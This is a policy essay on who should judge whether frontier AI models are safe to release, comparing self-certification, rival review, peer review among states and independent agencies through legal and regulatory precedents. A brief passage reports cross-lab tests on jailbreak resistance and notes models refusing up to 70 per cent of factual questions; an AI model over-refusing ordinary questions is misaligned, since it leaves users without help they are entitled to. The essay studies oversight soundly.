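A body with three or more members can reduce the last column to zero by banning swaps. For example, A can grade B, B can grade C and C can grade A. FATF lets its president choose the assessors, which also helps because a country cannot ask for a team that owes it a favour.

Even when swaps are banned, members can all be lenient to one another without making a deal, because each can see that the last few reports were gentle and expect the same treatment. Publishing the grades helps, because journalists, banks and rival governments can compare a country's rating with what they know about the country. Frontier developers have resisted publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish,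 because they feared for their trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

The other protection is a permanent staff. The OECD's legal analysts face no review of their own, and because they attend one review after another, they can tell when a team is treating one country more gently than the last. But member countries pay their salaries. In 2021 investigators found that leaders of the World Bank had pressed its staff to improve China's position in a ranking of business regulations, and the bank abandoned the ranking. FATF's voting rule protects its assessors better than relying on the staff's integrity would, because pressuring one or two members is not enough to overturn a country's rating.

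### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025 the two companies assessed each other's models simultaneously, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Each ran its internal tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some safeguards so that the tests would work.

Neither review was especially gentle. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, less well than its own reasoning models. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. They did well at following their developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* adds that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was susceptible to misuse.

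OpenAI pointed out that one of Claude's good results should be given less weight. People wrote the prompts for that test by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI then reused them on Claude. A rival's test can therefore make a model look better than it is without anyone intending it. To find Claude's weaknesses, a company would have had to develop new prompts by testing Claude itself.

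The exercise was useful research, but no model's release depended on it. All the models tested were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5, the successor to its own, before the results came out. Neither company checked the other's models against a risk threshold or graded them. OpenAI wrote that AI companies should "continue to hold each other accountable", but the exercise let the two companies do so only by publishing their results.

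OpenAI and Anthropic came close to agreeing on a more formal version in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* broke the story, and 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news bulletin, summarises the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, so the testing would have come too late to affect a model's first release.

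The companies dropped the plan, and their reasons remain unknown. Ehsan (2026) suggests some possible ones in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors. A tester learns where a rival's model fails, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. A rival's written warning would also be awkward evidence in court if the company released the model anyway and somebody got hurt. Ehsan concludes that such testing probably has to be compulsory, because a company that volunteers creates a record that its competitors avoid. This seems right about the incentives, but it is a guess about why this deal failed.

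### Rivals as reviewers

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has been the main promoter of peer review. In July 2026 he proposed that rival companies review frontier models before release, with the government as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He also suggested that the companies discuss safety on a call every few weeks. In September he said that companies should let competitors judge them rather than judge themselves, because competitors would raise the alarm. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that he wanted to include China's leading developers.

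Musk's version would improve on the 2025 exercise because the tests would come before release. He is also right that a competitor has a strong motive to find faults, but it has the same motive to exaggerate them, since delaying a rival's release by even a few weeks could be worth a great deal. Hobbes would have said that the company under review need not trust such a judge, at least on a finding like CB-2 that a third party cannot easily check.

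AI companies resemble INPO's members in that a disaster at one would bring public anger and new laws on the rest. But they are worse placed for peer review because they compete for the same customers, they have no mutual insurer to charge them more for a bad grade, and no American regulator can yet shut down a model the way the nuclear regulator shut down Peach Bottom.

Companies that judge their competitors' models strictly may still agree on lenient rules for all of them. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They modelled it on FINRA, which American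 stockbrokers fund to police themselves. But a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Nobody has yet specified what enforcement powers the AI body would have.

The new body would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release and accredit auditors. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* adds that the planners have not decided whether the body should test models itself. They expect Meta and many developers of open models to be outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry worry that the standards will keep such competitors out.

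Competition law complicates peer review among companies, since rivals who agree on when to release their products may be running a cartel. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies needed no waiver and compared their work to airlines' cooperation on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that two senators nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about certain dangers. The exemption would more clearly cover a warning about a biological threat than an agreement to withhold a model.

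### Reviewers who will never have a turn

Governments could use mutual evaluation to examine how other governments supervise their developers. Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed something close to this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries instead of companies, partly on the model of FATF. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries advanced chips. These restrictions would supply the kind of economic penalty that makes FATF's lists effective. They would be much harder to use against the United States, because many countries could not afford to stop trading with it.

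FATF works as a body of peers because every member has banks, but very few countries have a frontier developer. Suppose that only the United States and China have one in a body of 40 members, and that two reviewers chosen by lot from the other 39 examine the American system. The chance that neither reviewer is Chinese is 37 in 39, or about 95 per cent. Nearly every review would therefore be done by countries that will never undergo the same review themselves.

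Using reviewers from countries without frontier developers removes much of the temptation to trade leniency, because Kenya, for example, has no developer for the United States to go easy on. But it also removes a restraint on reviewers, who no longer have to worry that their own country's companies will be held to the same standard. A French official who sets an impossible standard for Japanese banks knows that French banks will have to meet it too. Kenya has no companies that would have to meet an impossible standard its officials set for American AI developers. The American government would object to this and might leave the arrangement. Kenya could reply that its people share the danger, but that would make it an interested party too.

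The two powers could also trade things other than grades for leniency, because they control access to advanced models, chips and investment. A government that hopes for these will hesitate to sign a hostile report. Review by the two powers alone would be worse. Each would always grade the other, as in the top row of the table on leniency, and they could either swap favours or accuse each other indiscriminately. Either way, the other 38 members would learn little.

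Expertise is also uneven. An official who has supervised a bank can understand another country's bank supervisors, but few people outside the frontier developers have ever decided whether a model is safe to release. A permanent secretariat and staff from the national AI institutes that already test models together could each fill some of the gap.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a precedent for such lopsided membership. Most of its parties have no nuclear power plants, but they may question those that do, and neighbours such as Austria and Ireland have good reason to ask. The nuclear states accepted this questioning under a system with no inspectors or grades. They might not have accepted it if Austria could have helped give a French reactor a failing grade.

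An AI body could review every member if it covered matters that concern all of them. Every government can report how it handles warnings about dangerous models, whether its hospitals and power companies are prepared for AI-assisted attacks, and how it protects any large data centres on its territory. Kenya would then be reviewed too, instead of only reviewing others. But the United States could review Kenya's hospitals leniently in return for a favourable review of an American model. The body would therefore need to keep these general reviews separate from reviews of models, and use FATF's rule for overturning grades in both.

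## When is it justified to let an interested party judge?

If only people with a stake know enough to judge a model, an absolute rule against judging one's own case would leave nobody to judge it. Vermeule argues that the rule was never absolute and calls it a "half-truth". He agrees that bias is a risk, but treats impartiality as one good among several. He thinks a critic who objects that an arrangement breaks the rule must also show that somebody disinterested could decide instead, and that using them would do more good than harm.

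### Somebody has to decide last

In *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether it could overrule state courts on federal law. Opponents feared that federal judges would use this power to enlarge their own authority. Justice Joseph Story replied that the final decision must rest somewhere, and "wherever it may be vested it is susceptible of abuse". If the Supreme Court lacked this power, state courts would be the final judges of their own authority.

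The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses the same reasoning against people who cite the own-case rule to argue that courts should be able to strike down laws, since a legislature should not judge the limits of its own power. He replies that a court reviewing the legislature also judges the limits of its own power. Somebody's decision has to be final, or appeals would go on for ever, which was Hobbes's worry about judging the sovereign. Vermeule adds that letting the court and the legislature each decide for themselves doesn't solve the problem, because each then judges its own case.

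James Landis made a similar argument about bias when he defended the American regulatory agencies of the 1930s. Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission bring charges and then decide them, and critics wanted judges to decide them instead. Landis answered that judges had formed their opinions in an earlier era and would read those opinions into new laws they disliked. He thought it unfair to compare an agency with a perfectly impartial judge, because the real alternative was a judge with a different bias.

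Story and Waldron are right that somebody must have the last word, but whoever has it need not have a stake in who wins. A final court has an interest in its own authority, but usually none in the canal company whose case it is hearing. Some institution will likewise have the last word on whether an AI model is safe and will have to judge the limits of its own mandate, but that doesn't justify giving the role to the company selling the model.

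Landis's comparison is more useful. An outside panel might include auditors who want more business, or experts who formed their views of AI when models were much weaker. Anyone who proposes such a panel has to show that its biases are smaller than the developer's, or at least less dangerous.

### The rule of necessity

Under the courts' rule of necessity, an interested judge may decide a case if nobody else can hear it, and in the traditional version of the rule, the judge must do so. The rule's earliest recorded use was in 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford was allowed to judge a case in which he was a party because there was no provision for appointing anyone else.

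The leading American example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Will* (1980). Congress had cancelled or reduced pay rises for senior officials, including federal judges, in four successive years. A group of judges sued, because the Constitution forbids cutting judges' pay while they are in office. When too few justices can sit, the Supreme Court can normally send a case to a court of appeals, but here every federal judge had an interest in the result. The justices therefore heard the case themselves, reasoning that otherwise some litigants would have no court to go to. They ruled for the judges on two of the four years and against them on the other two.

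Vermeule doubts that this was necessary. If a case can't go ahead without a biased judge, perhaps it should not go ahead. The judges could also have taken their complaint to Congress like anyone else. He thinks the best defence of the rule is that the public benefits when politicians cannot punish judges by cutting their pay.

Necessity justifies letting an interested party judge only when no substitute is available. The law firm Wiggin and Dana (2019) explains that lower federal courts can usually avoid the problem by borrowing judges from elsewhere. The Supreme Court has no substitutes, and Justice Antonin Scalia gave this as one reason for refusing in 2004 to withdraw from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, his friend and hunting companion.

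English law also puts duties on the interested judge. Max Kingsley ran a company that owned six of London's twenty casinos. In January 1993 the Gaming Board, which regulated casinos, recorded that it had enough evidence to find him unfit to direct a casino. Three Board members who had taken part in that decision heard his case in April 1994 and revoked the certificates he needed to work in the industry. Kingsley had asked for an independent tribunal, but the Board replied that the law did not let it hand over the decision.

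The High Court found no real danger that bias had caused injustice. It added that necessity would have made the decision valid anyway, if certain conditions were met. Members affected by bias must withdraw if they lawfully can, and those who cannot must try their best to avoid its effects. The body must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

Kingsley had more success at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Case of Kingsley v. the United Kingdom* (2000), the court held unanimously that he had been denied a fair hearing, because the English courts could not send his case to an impartial body for a fresh decision. So a decision can be upheld under the rule of necessity and still violate the right to a fair hearing. Kingsley had claimed more than £4.3 million for lost salary and pension, but received £13,500 towards his legal costs.

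Australia's High Court has dealt with doubts about a regulator's impartiality by excluding some of its members instead of the whole body. In 1990, according to a summary by 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, the court allowed the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal to hold an inquiry into the broadcaster John Laws, provided that the two members who had ruled on an earlier preliminary inquiry did not take part.

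None of these cases squarely decides whether a party that *created* the necessity may rely on it. The Gaming Board case comes closest, because the Board caused the appearance of bias by making up its mind early, and the English courts would still have let it decide. But Parliament, not the Board, had ruled out any other judge. If an interested party has driven away the other possible judges, it should have to bring them back before it can plead necessity. Otherwise anyone could escape the own-case rule by making sure nobody else could judge.

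A frontier developer would be in that position if it kept outsiders away from a model and then argued that only its own staff understood it. Unlike the Gaming Board, it could let somebody else in without a change in the law. The same problem could arise under the EU code's exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, because few evaluators will apply if the developer offers them too little time or access.

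### What only the developer knows

Most AI developers would have to argue that a disinterested judge exists but would do the job worse, which is a weaker argument than necessity. Vermeule illustrates the trade-off between impartiality and knowledge with juries. Medieval English courts chose jurors from the neighbourhood, who might already know something about the case. Modern courts exclude people who know about it, which makes juries more impartial but less informed.

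Regulators often choose knowledge over impartiality. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court let a state medical board investigate a doctor and then decide whether to suspend his licence. Coke had condemned a very similar combination of roles in *Dr Bonham's Case*. The justices thought banning such combinations would invalidate too many procedures that were working well.

Developers have a stronger claim to special knowledge than a medical board does, because other doctors can examine a patient but nobody else has an unreleased model. Much of this advantage comes from access, though, which developers can give to outsiders, as Anthropic has done with METR and the UK institute.

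Skill is harder to transfer, but outsiders can hire or borrow skilled people, as INPO borrows engineers from nuclear operators. A borrowed engineer who will return to the developer still has a stake, so they should advise without voting, as the Permanent Court's assessors did. The developer's staff will probably always know some things that are hard to write down, such as how a model tends to behave after months of use. That is a good reason for outsiders to question them at length, but it doesn't justify letting them judge.

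### Speed, secrecy and independence

Vermeule also argues that a biased official may be valuable because they will act when others would not, or act sooner. He calls this "energy", a word from the debates over the United States Constitution. Some delegates did not want presidents to be able to pardon traitors, who might be the president's own accomplices. Alexander Hamilton defended the power because a well-timed pardon could end a rebellion, while waiting for a legislature to meet might sometimes be fatal.

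AI also advances quickly, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the UK institute's hacking test showed. If outsiders took a year to approve a model, it would be obsolete by the time they finished.

However, Hamilton's argument applies much better to stopping a model than to releasing one. A developer that discovers its model helping somebody make a pathogen should shut off access without waiting for a committee. Delaying a release costs the company money and makes customers wait, but it rarely destroys an opportunity permanently. In exceptional cases, such as an urgent repair to a safeguard, the developer could release the change provisionally while outsiders review it. For ordinary releases, outsiders could start reviewing the model while the developer is still training it.

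Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because a detailed explanation of how a model could help with a weapon might help somebody build one. The evidence therefore cannot go to everyone affected, but it can go to a few people with security clearance, who could publish their conclusion without the dangerous details. When the International Atomic Energy Agency investigated Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in the 1990s, it used weapons specialists from states that already had nuclear weapons, so these specialists had less to learn from what they saw.

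Relying on judges with clearance works better within a country than between countries. A government that grants clearance also chooses the judges, and it could clear only people it expects to agree with it. In the nuclear case, the specialists came from states with strong interests of their own. Kenya would still have to trust people it had not chosen, though it might reasonably trust a finding signed by specialists from several rival states.

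Independence can also be a reason to let someone judge their own case. At the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, James Madison thought it "indecent" for members of Congress to set their own pay. But he opposed letting the states pay them, because that would make members dependent on the states. The Convention let Congress set its own pay.

A developer could similarly say that a government that controls every release might use that power to punish a company for criticising it or refusing a military contract. That fear is reasonable, but letting companies appeal to an independent court would address it with less risk to the public than self-certification.

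Cost matters little here, though Vermeule lists it as another reason for departing from the rule. At the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, an audit at their second level would cost $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year from AI.

### When every state has a stake

Perhaps no state is disinterested. The states able to test frontier models want to win the AI race or to stay friendly with a country that might win it, and the rest want to protect their own people. The usual response is to let states with opposed interests check each other, as Madison hoped rival institutions would.

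Vermeule gives the example of local tennis tournaments, where referees are too expensive for the early rounds, so each player calls the balls on their own side in or out. Most calls are honest because a player who cheats can expect the opponent to cheat back. But self-serving calls increase late in the match, when the points matter most and there is little time left to retaliate.

Two AI powers that judged their own models might behave in the same way. Each would have reason to report honestly on routine releases, because it would want honest reports in return. But if one believed that its next model would put it permanently ahead, it would have much less to fear from retaliation, and that model could be the most dangerous of all. Tennis players can also see where the ball lands on the other side of the net, whereas the powers would first have to give each other enough access to notice a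 wrong judgment.

### Other ways to guard against self-dealing

Vermeule points out that even where an interested party must decide, there are precautions other than removing it, which he calls "substitute protections". One is a penalty after the decision. At the Philadelphia Convention, James Wilson answered the worry that a guilty president might pardon traitors by saying that Congress could impeach such a president. A president might use a pardon to escape prison, but not to stay in office.

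For AI companies, the nearest equivalent is liability, the duty to pay for harm they cause. It gives a developer a reason to judge carefully, but only up to the amount the developer can pay. Suppose a release would earn $1 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the gain. But a company with only $50 billion can pay no more than that, so its expected bill is 1 per cent of $50 billion, or $500 million, and the release still looks profitable. Victims might also struggle to prove that a particular model had helped their attacker.

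A higher voting threshold is a safeguard that applies before the decision is made. Each chamber of Congress may expel its own members, and Madison proposed requiring a two-thirds vote so that a simple majority could not expel its opponents. Gouverneur Morris objected that a small faction could then protect a member who deserved expulsion.

A company's safety committee could adopt the same idea by requiring a unanimous vote to release a model, and it would then face a different form of Morris's problem. Suppose each of three members has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging any model, independently of the others.

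| Votes needed to release | A dangerous model passes | The committee blocks a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 1% | 49% |

Blocking many safe models may be worth it if a dangerous one could kill thousands of people. But if all three members hold shares in the company and want the same answer, the second and third votes may add little.

Incident reporting makes bad decisions more likely to be discovered. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer still has to notice the incident and decide that it qualifies, and the gap in Anthropic's biological filters lasted eleven months.

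Whistleblowers can help with that, because they see the same systems as the people making the decision. But they may be afraid to speak up, as some of Boeing's employees were. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it mainly protects people whose job is to assess or manage those risks, so an engineer on another team who sees the problem may have less protection. A whistleblower also needs to reach someone who can act before the release, because after that the warning may serve only as evidence in a lawsuit.

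None of these protections fully answers Hobbes's argument from trust. *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law*, a post on the American legal blog Take Care, considers a president who shuts down an investigation into himself because he knows he is innocent. He may be right, but he will find it nearly impossible to convince anyone who did not already believe him. A developer that clears its own model has the same problem, however good its reasons for deciding alone. This loss of trust should count against letting an interested party judge, and Vermeule's list of competing values makes it easy to overlook.

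### What each side has to answer

People who invoke the own-case rule should be able to name a less interested judge and describe the drawbacks of using that judge. Those who want an exception should be able to explain why nobody else can do the job, or why the drawbacks of using someone else are too great, and what will stop the interested party from favouring itself. The answers can differ even for two decisions about the same model.

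| | Shutting off a model during an emergency | Releasing a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the conflict avoidable? | Often not in time | Usually, if the developer grants access |
| What would it cost to avoid it? | Hours or days of further harm | An audit fee and perhaps some weeks' delay |
| What else guards against self-dealing? | The developer loses money by shutting the model off, so it has little reason to do so falsely | Liability, incident reports and whistleblowers, which may come too late |

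A developer should therefore be free to stop its own model without asking anyone. It has a much weaker case for deciding alone to release the model, or to switch it back on after an emergency, because by then there is usually time for someone else to review the decision.

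## What separation of roles would satisfy the rule?

A developer can still make some decisions when someone else reviews its release. Separation of roles means giving responsibility for the threshold, the tests, the certificate and the appeal to bodies that do not share the developer's stake, though some of the five decisions need much more separation than others. European food regulators, chemical weapons inspectors and nuclear inspectors have all had to work out how much responsibility an interested party can safely keep.

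### Writing the threshold and running the tests

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses how dangerous a pesticide or food additive is, but the European Commission and the member states decide whether to allow it, and they may consider other legitimate factors besides the science. The EU set up EFSA in 2002 after a series of food crises. EFSA's *Policy on Independence and Scientific Decision-Making Processes* (2011) describes the arrangement as a "functional separation of risk assessment and risk management".

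An AI threshold determines how much risk people have to live with. That is a question for risk managers, so someone who answers to the people at risk should set the threshold. The developer can advise. At a minimum, it should not have the deciding vote, and nobody should be able to change the threshold between a model's tests and the verdict on that model. Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold just before it released Claude Opus 4.8 would probably fail the second condition, even if the new wording was better. For dangers that cross borders, such as pathogens, the developer's home government should not set the threshold alone either, because it does not answer to most of the people at risk.

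Testing needs only partial separation. EU law makes a food company prove that its product is safe, so the company pays for the studies and submits them. Because a company could submit only the favorable studies, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) requires both the company and the laboratory to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of every study commissioned to support an application. EFSA can then ask about any study the company leaves out. In serious controversies, the European Commission can also order new studies at public expense to check the company's evidence.

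The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on interested parties in a similar way. Each state keeps accounts of its own nuclear material, and the agency checks those accounts against its own measurements.

So a developer could run the tests itself, as long as it registers each test beforehand and an outsider can see every result and repeat any test. This would stop a company from trying five test setups and reporting only the best score. But the laboratory's separate notice would be hard to copy, because a frontier developer mostly tests its models with its own staff on its own computers. An outsider would instead have to compare the register with the computers' logs, which requires far more access than reading a report.

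### Interpreting the results and clearing the model

Interpreting test results needs the strictest separation, at least where it depends on expert judgement that nobody can check by repeating a test. At a minimum, the people who decide what the results mean should have no stake in the answer.

The rules that EFSA (2024) applies to its scientific panels show what separating roles involves. Nobody may sit on a panel while working for a campaign group or a company that EFSA's work affects, or while holding any investment in such a company. Experts must declare their interests for the past five years, and must wait two years after consulting for a private interest in the panel's field before joining. Private money may make up no more than 25 per cent of their research budget in that field. EFSA also excludes officials who manage risks, so that the people who decide whether to allow a product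 do not also assess the science.

EFSA can waive some of these rules for its working groups, but never the ban on investments and current jobs. It publishes each waiver, and an expert who receives one may not chair the group. An AI panel would probably need waivers more often, because it would have fewer experts to choose from. EFSA can recruit from all of Europe, yet a 2018 review found that fewer scientists were applying to join its panels.

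Testers can also report results that need less interpretation. Under the IAEA's standard agreement with states, inspectors report how much nuclear material they cannot account for and how accurate that figure is. The agency's Board of Governors then considers whether it can rule out diversion to weapons. AI testers could likewise publish a score with its margin of error and leave the verdict to the panel.

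The certificate should come from a body that gains nothing from the release and can refuse certification even when a model falls below the threshold. The European Union's general food law lets authorities restrict a product they have reason to suspect is unsafe, even if it meets every specific rule. If the certifier lacked a similar power, a company that had persuaded the rule-writers to set a lenient threshold would not need to influence anyone else. Honest testers would report that its model was below the threshold, and an honest certifier would have to approve it.

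### Challenging the finding

At a minimum, whoever hears a challenge to a finding should not have made that finding, and the people the finding puts at risk should be able to bring a challenge. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states an unusually strong version of this right. Any of its 193 members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state must let the inspectors in. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and an annex on *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* set out the procedure.

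1. The accusing state sends its request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. The OPCW's Director-General checks that the request is complete.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all the Council's members, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part.
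3. The Director-General picks the inspectors, none of whom may come from either state. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival.
4. The accused state must give them access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or logging off computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is not breaking the convention.
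5. The inspectors have up to 84 hours at the site, unless the accused state agrees to more. They must show it a draft report within 20 days of finishing.

Stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, the other 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them decline to stop it. Excluding the accuser makes no difference to the count, since it would hardly vote to stop an inspection it requested, and excluding the accused removes only one vote to stop it. It matters much more that the inspection goes ahead by default. Suppose 15 of the 39 are allies of the accused and vote to stop the inspection, nine support the accuser, and 15 abstain to avoid offending anyone. The inspection goes ahead because only 15 members voted to stop it, but it would fail if it needed majority approval.

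| Rule | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of all members must approve the inspection | 9 in favour, 21 needed | No inspection |
| Everyone except the accused must agree to the inspection | 15 allies object | No inspection |
| Three-quarters of all members must vote to stop the inspection | 15 against it, 31 needed | Inspection |

Russia's 2022 request for a biological weapons inquiry faced the opposite default, since it needed nine votes in the Security Council to begin.

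The Chemical Weapons Convention separates roles less well once the inspectors have reported. The Council decides whether anyone broke the rules. The accusing and accused states may both take part in that review, and Article IX does not stop them from voting if they are Council members. Decisions of substance normally need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so 14 members can block a finding. The accused state therefore has no say in whether inspectors come but may have a vote on what they found, although the own-case rule applies most directly to that second decision.

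The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported in July that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997, and that 51 members had not designated the points of entry where inspectors would arrive. In October the Director-General told the Council that the OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves (OPCW (2025)).

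Governments have had serious accusations to make. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* cites an inquiry that held Russia responsible for a death from the nerve agent Novichok in England in 2018. But it calls on Russia to answer questions under a milder part of Article IX, where the accused state supplies its own explanation. Governments may avoid challenge inspections because they would have to reveal intelligence, could face a request in return, and would strengthen the accused state's position if the inspectors found nothing. An AI agency should therefore also inspect routinely, or be able to open a case itself, so that no government has to make the accusation.

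### How separate bodies fall short

A body can be legally separate from the states and companies it judges but still depend on them. The table compares the three systems on the points where such dependence can arise.

| | Chemical weapons inspectors | Nuclear inspectors | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Director-General picks the team from a list that states can object to in advance | The agency needs the state's consent to each inspector | The director selects the experts and the board appoints them |
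| Funding | Member states | The agency and the state usually each pay their own costs | The EU budget, though companies pay for their own studies |
| Access | Any site, with unrelated secrets covered | All civilian nuclear material in most states | The company's studies, published research and occasional public studies |
| Publication | The report goes to all member states | Mostly confidential | Most of the evidence is public, except for trade secrets |
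| Voting | Neither party can vote on stopping an inspection | The state may join the Board's discussion of its agreement | The Commission and member states decide |
| Appeal | The full membership can consider the Council's recommendations | Arbitration, but not over a Board finding that diversion cannot be ruled out | The EU's courts |

Axios' *IAEA* (2023) reports that in September 2023 Iran used its say over appointments to withdraw its approval of several IAEA inspectors, who made up about a third of the agency's most experienced group there. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, protested but conceded that Iran's agreement with the agency allowed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this better. Under its *General Rules of Verification*, an objection to an inspector takes 30 days to come into effect, and a state that has received notice of an inspection may not remove anyone from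 the team.

The largest gap in nuclear safeguards is in their coverage of the most powerful states. By May 2023, 182 states had agreements covering all their civilian nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) instead offer particular facilities, and the agency chooses among them. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, says that since 1980 the agency has inspected twelve of the facilities the NRC licenses. These states may also withdraw material from safeguards. For 2024, the agency found that the material it checked had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards", as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. If an AI agency copied these terms, the United States and China would choose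 which models its inspectors could see.

EFSA has subtler problems. Its management board includes industry representatives, who must act in the public interest. EU legislators reasoned that this was safe because the board deals with administration and money, but it also appoints the scientific experts. The Commission, a risk manager, decides when to order an extra study, so the scientists cannot order one when they distrust a company's evidence.

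### The proposed AI bodies

Under Trager, Harack and colleagues' plan to certify countries, an international organisation would check how governments supervised their own developers. This would keep most technical secrets within each country. It would also leave the home government to test each model, interpret the results and clear the model for sale, and the organisation might not discover that a government had been too lenient until the model was on sale.

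An international agency with its own inspectors would go further. OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the most advanced AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA, with power to inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. Such an agency could take over testing, interpretation and certification. The nuclear comparison is imperfect, though, because inspectors can weigh uranium but have no equally direct way to measure whether a model could replace a rare expert.

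The United Nations has created a much more modest body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provide for 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four seats. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them. The first members took office in February 2026.

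The panel summarises existing research in one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It has no power to test models or demand unpublished data, and its work excludes military AI. It can therefore help governments write thresholds, but it cannot settle a dispute about a particular model.

The UN panel's rules on conflicts of interest are tolerable because it only summarises published research and other scientists can check the summary, but they would not be tolerable for a panel that cleared models using secret evidence. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures current. But the resolution does not list any interest that disqualifies a member, apart from working for the UN, or specify who would remove a member. Members come from companies and governments as well as universities, according to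 Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre, and companies may donate to the panel if the donations are public.

Governments have objected to the panel's members anyway. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated. The United States complained that the selection was not transparent. Governments would presumably care much more about the membership of a body that could stop a release.

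### One model under four designs

Suppose a company in State A announces that its new model falls below the threshold for helping someone make a pathogen. State B believes the company gave the model too little time in the tests and that the model is above the threshold. The table shows what would happen under four designs. The agency in the last column is hypothetical and has a 41-member council, modelled on the OPCW's but with some changes.

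| | Self-certification | Auditor paid by the company | Peer review, consensus minus one | Separate agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threshold? | The company | The company | The member states, including A and B | The member states, before any dispute |
| Who runs the test? | The company | The company, and the auditor repeats some of it | The company or A's national AI institute | Inspectors from neither A nor B |
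| Who interprets the result? | The company | The company, and the auditor gives an opinion | A's institute, and reviewers from other states assess its work | Experts with no stake |
| Who clears the model? | The company | The company | A's government | The agency, under a council that excludes A and B |
| Who hears B's challenge? | Nobody | Nobody | The members, through their report on A | An appeal panel that took no part in the finding |
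| Who can block an adverse finding? | The company | The company, by limiting access | Any ally of A | 31 of the 39 other council members |
| How long might it take? | No extra time | Weeks to months | Up to 18 months | About four weeks to a draft report |
| Who learns the secrets? | Nobody outside | The auditor | Foreign officials see A's files | A few inspectors, at the company's site |

Under self-certification, B can only publish its objections. A company-paid auditor might well notice that the tests were too short, but it works for the company, and B has no right to ask it anything. Even if the auditor agreed with B, the company could still release the model.

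Peer review gives B a voice, but an ally of A could still block the report. It is also slow. FATF allows up to 18 months to review a whole country, and although reviewing one model should be quicker, Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. At that pace, a company could release seven more models before an 18-month review ended. Peer review is better suited to checking whether A's institute is generally too lenient than to deciding whether one model is dangerous.

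The estimate for the agency comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits: 12 hours' notice, 108 hours to get access, 84 hours of inspection and 20 days for the draft report, or 28.5 days in all. The inspectors would need to prepare their tests beforehand. A 16-hour planning exercise like the one for Mythos 5.2 might fit into the 84 hours of inspection, but recruiting the participants and designing the scenario would not.

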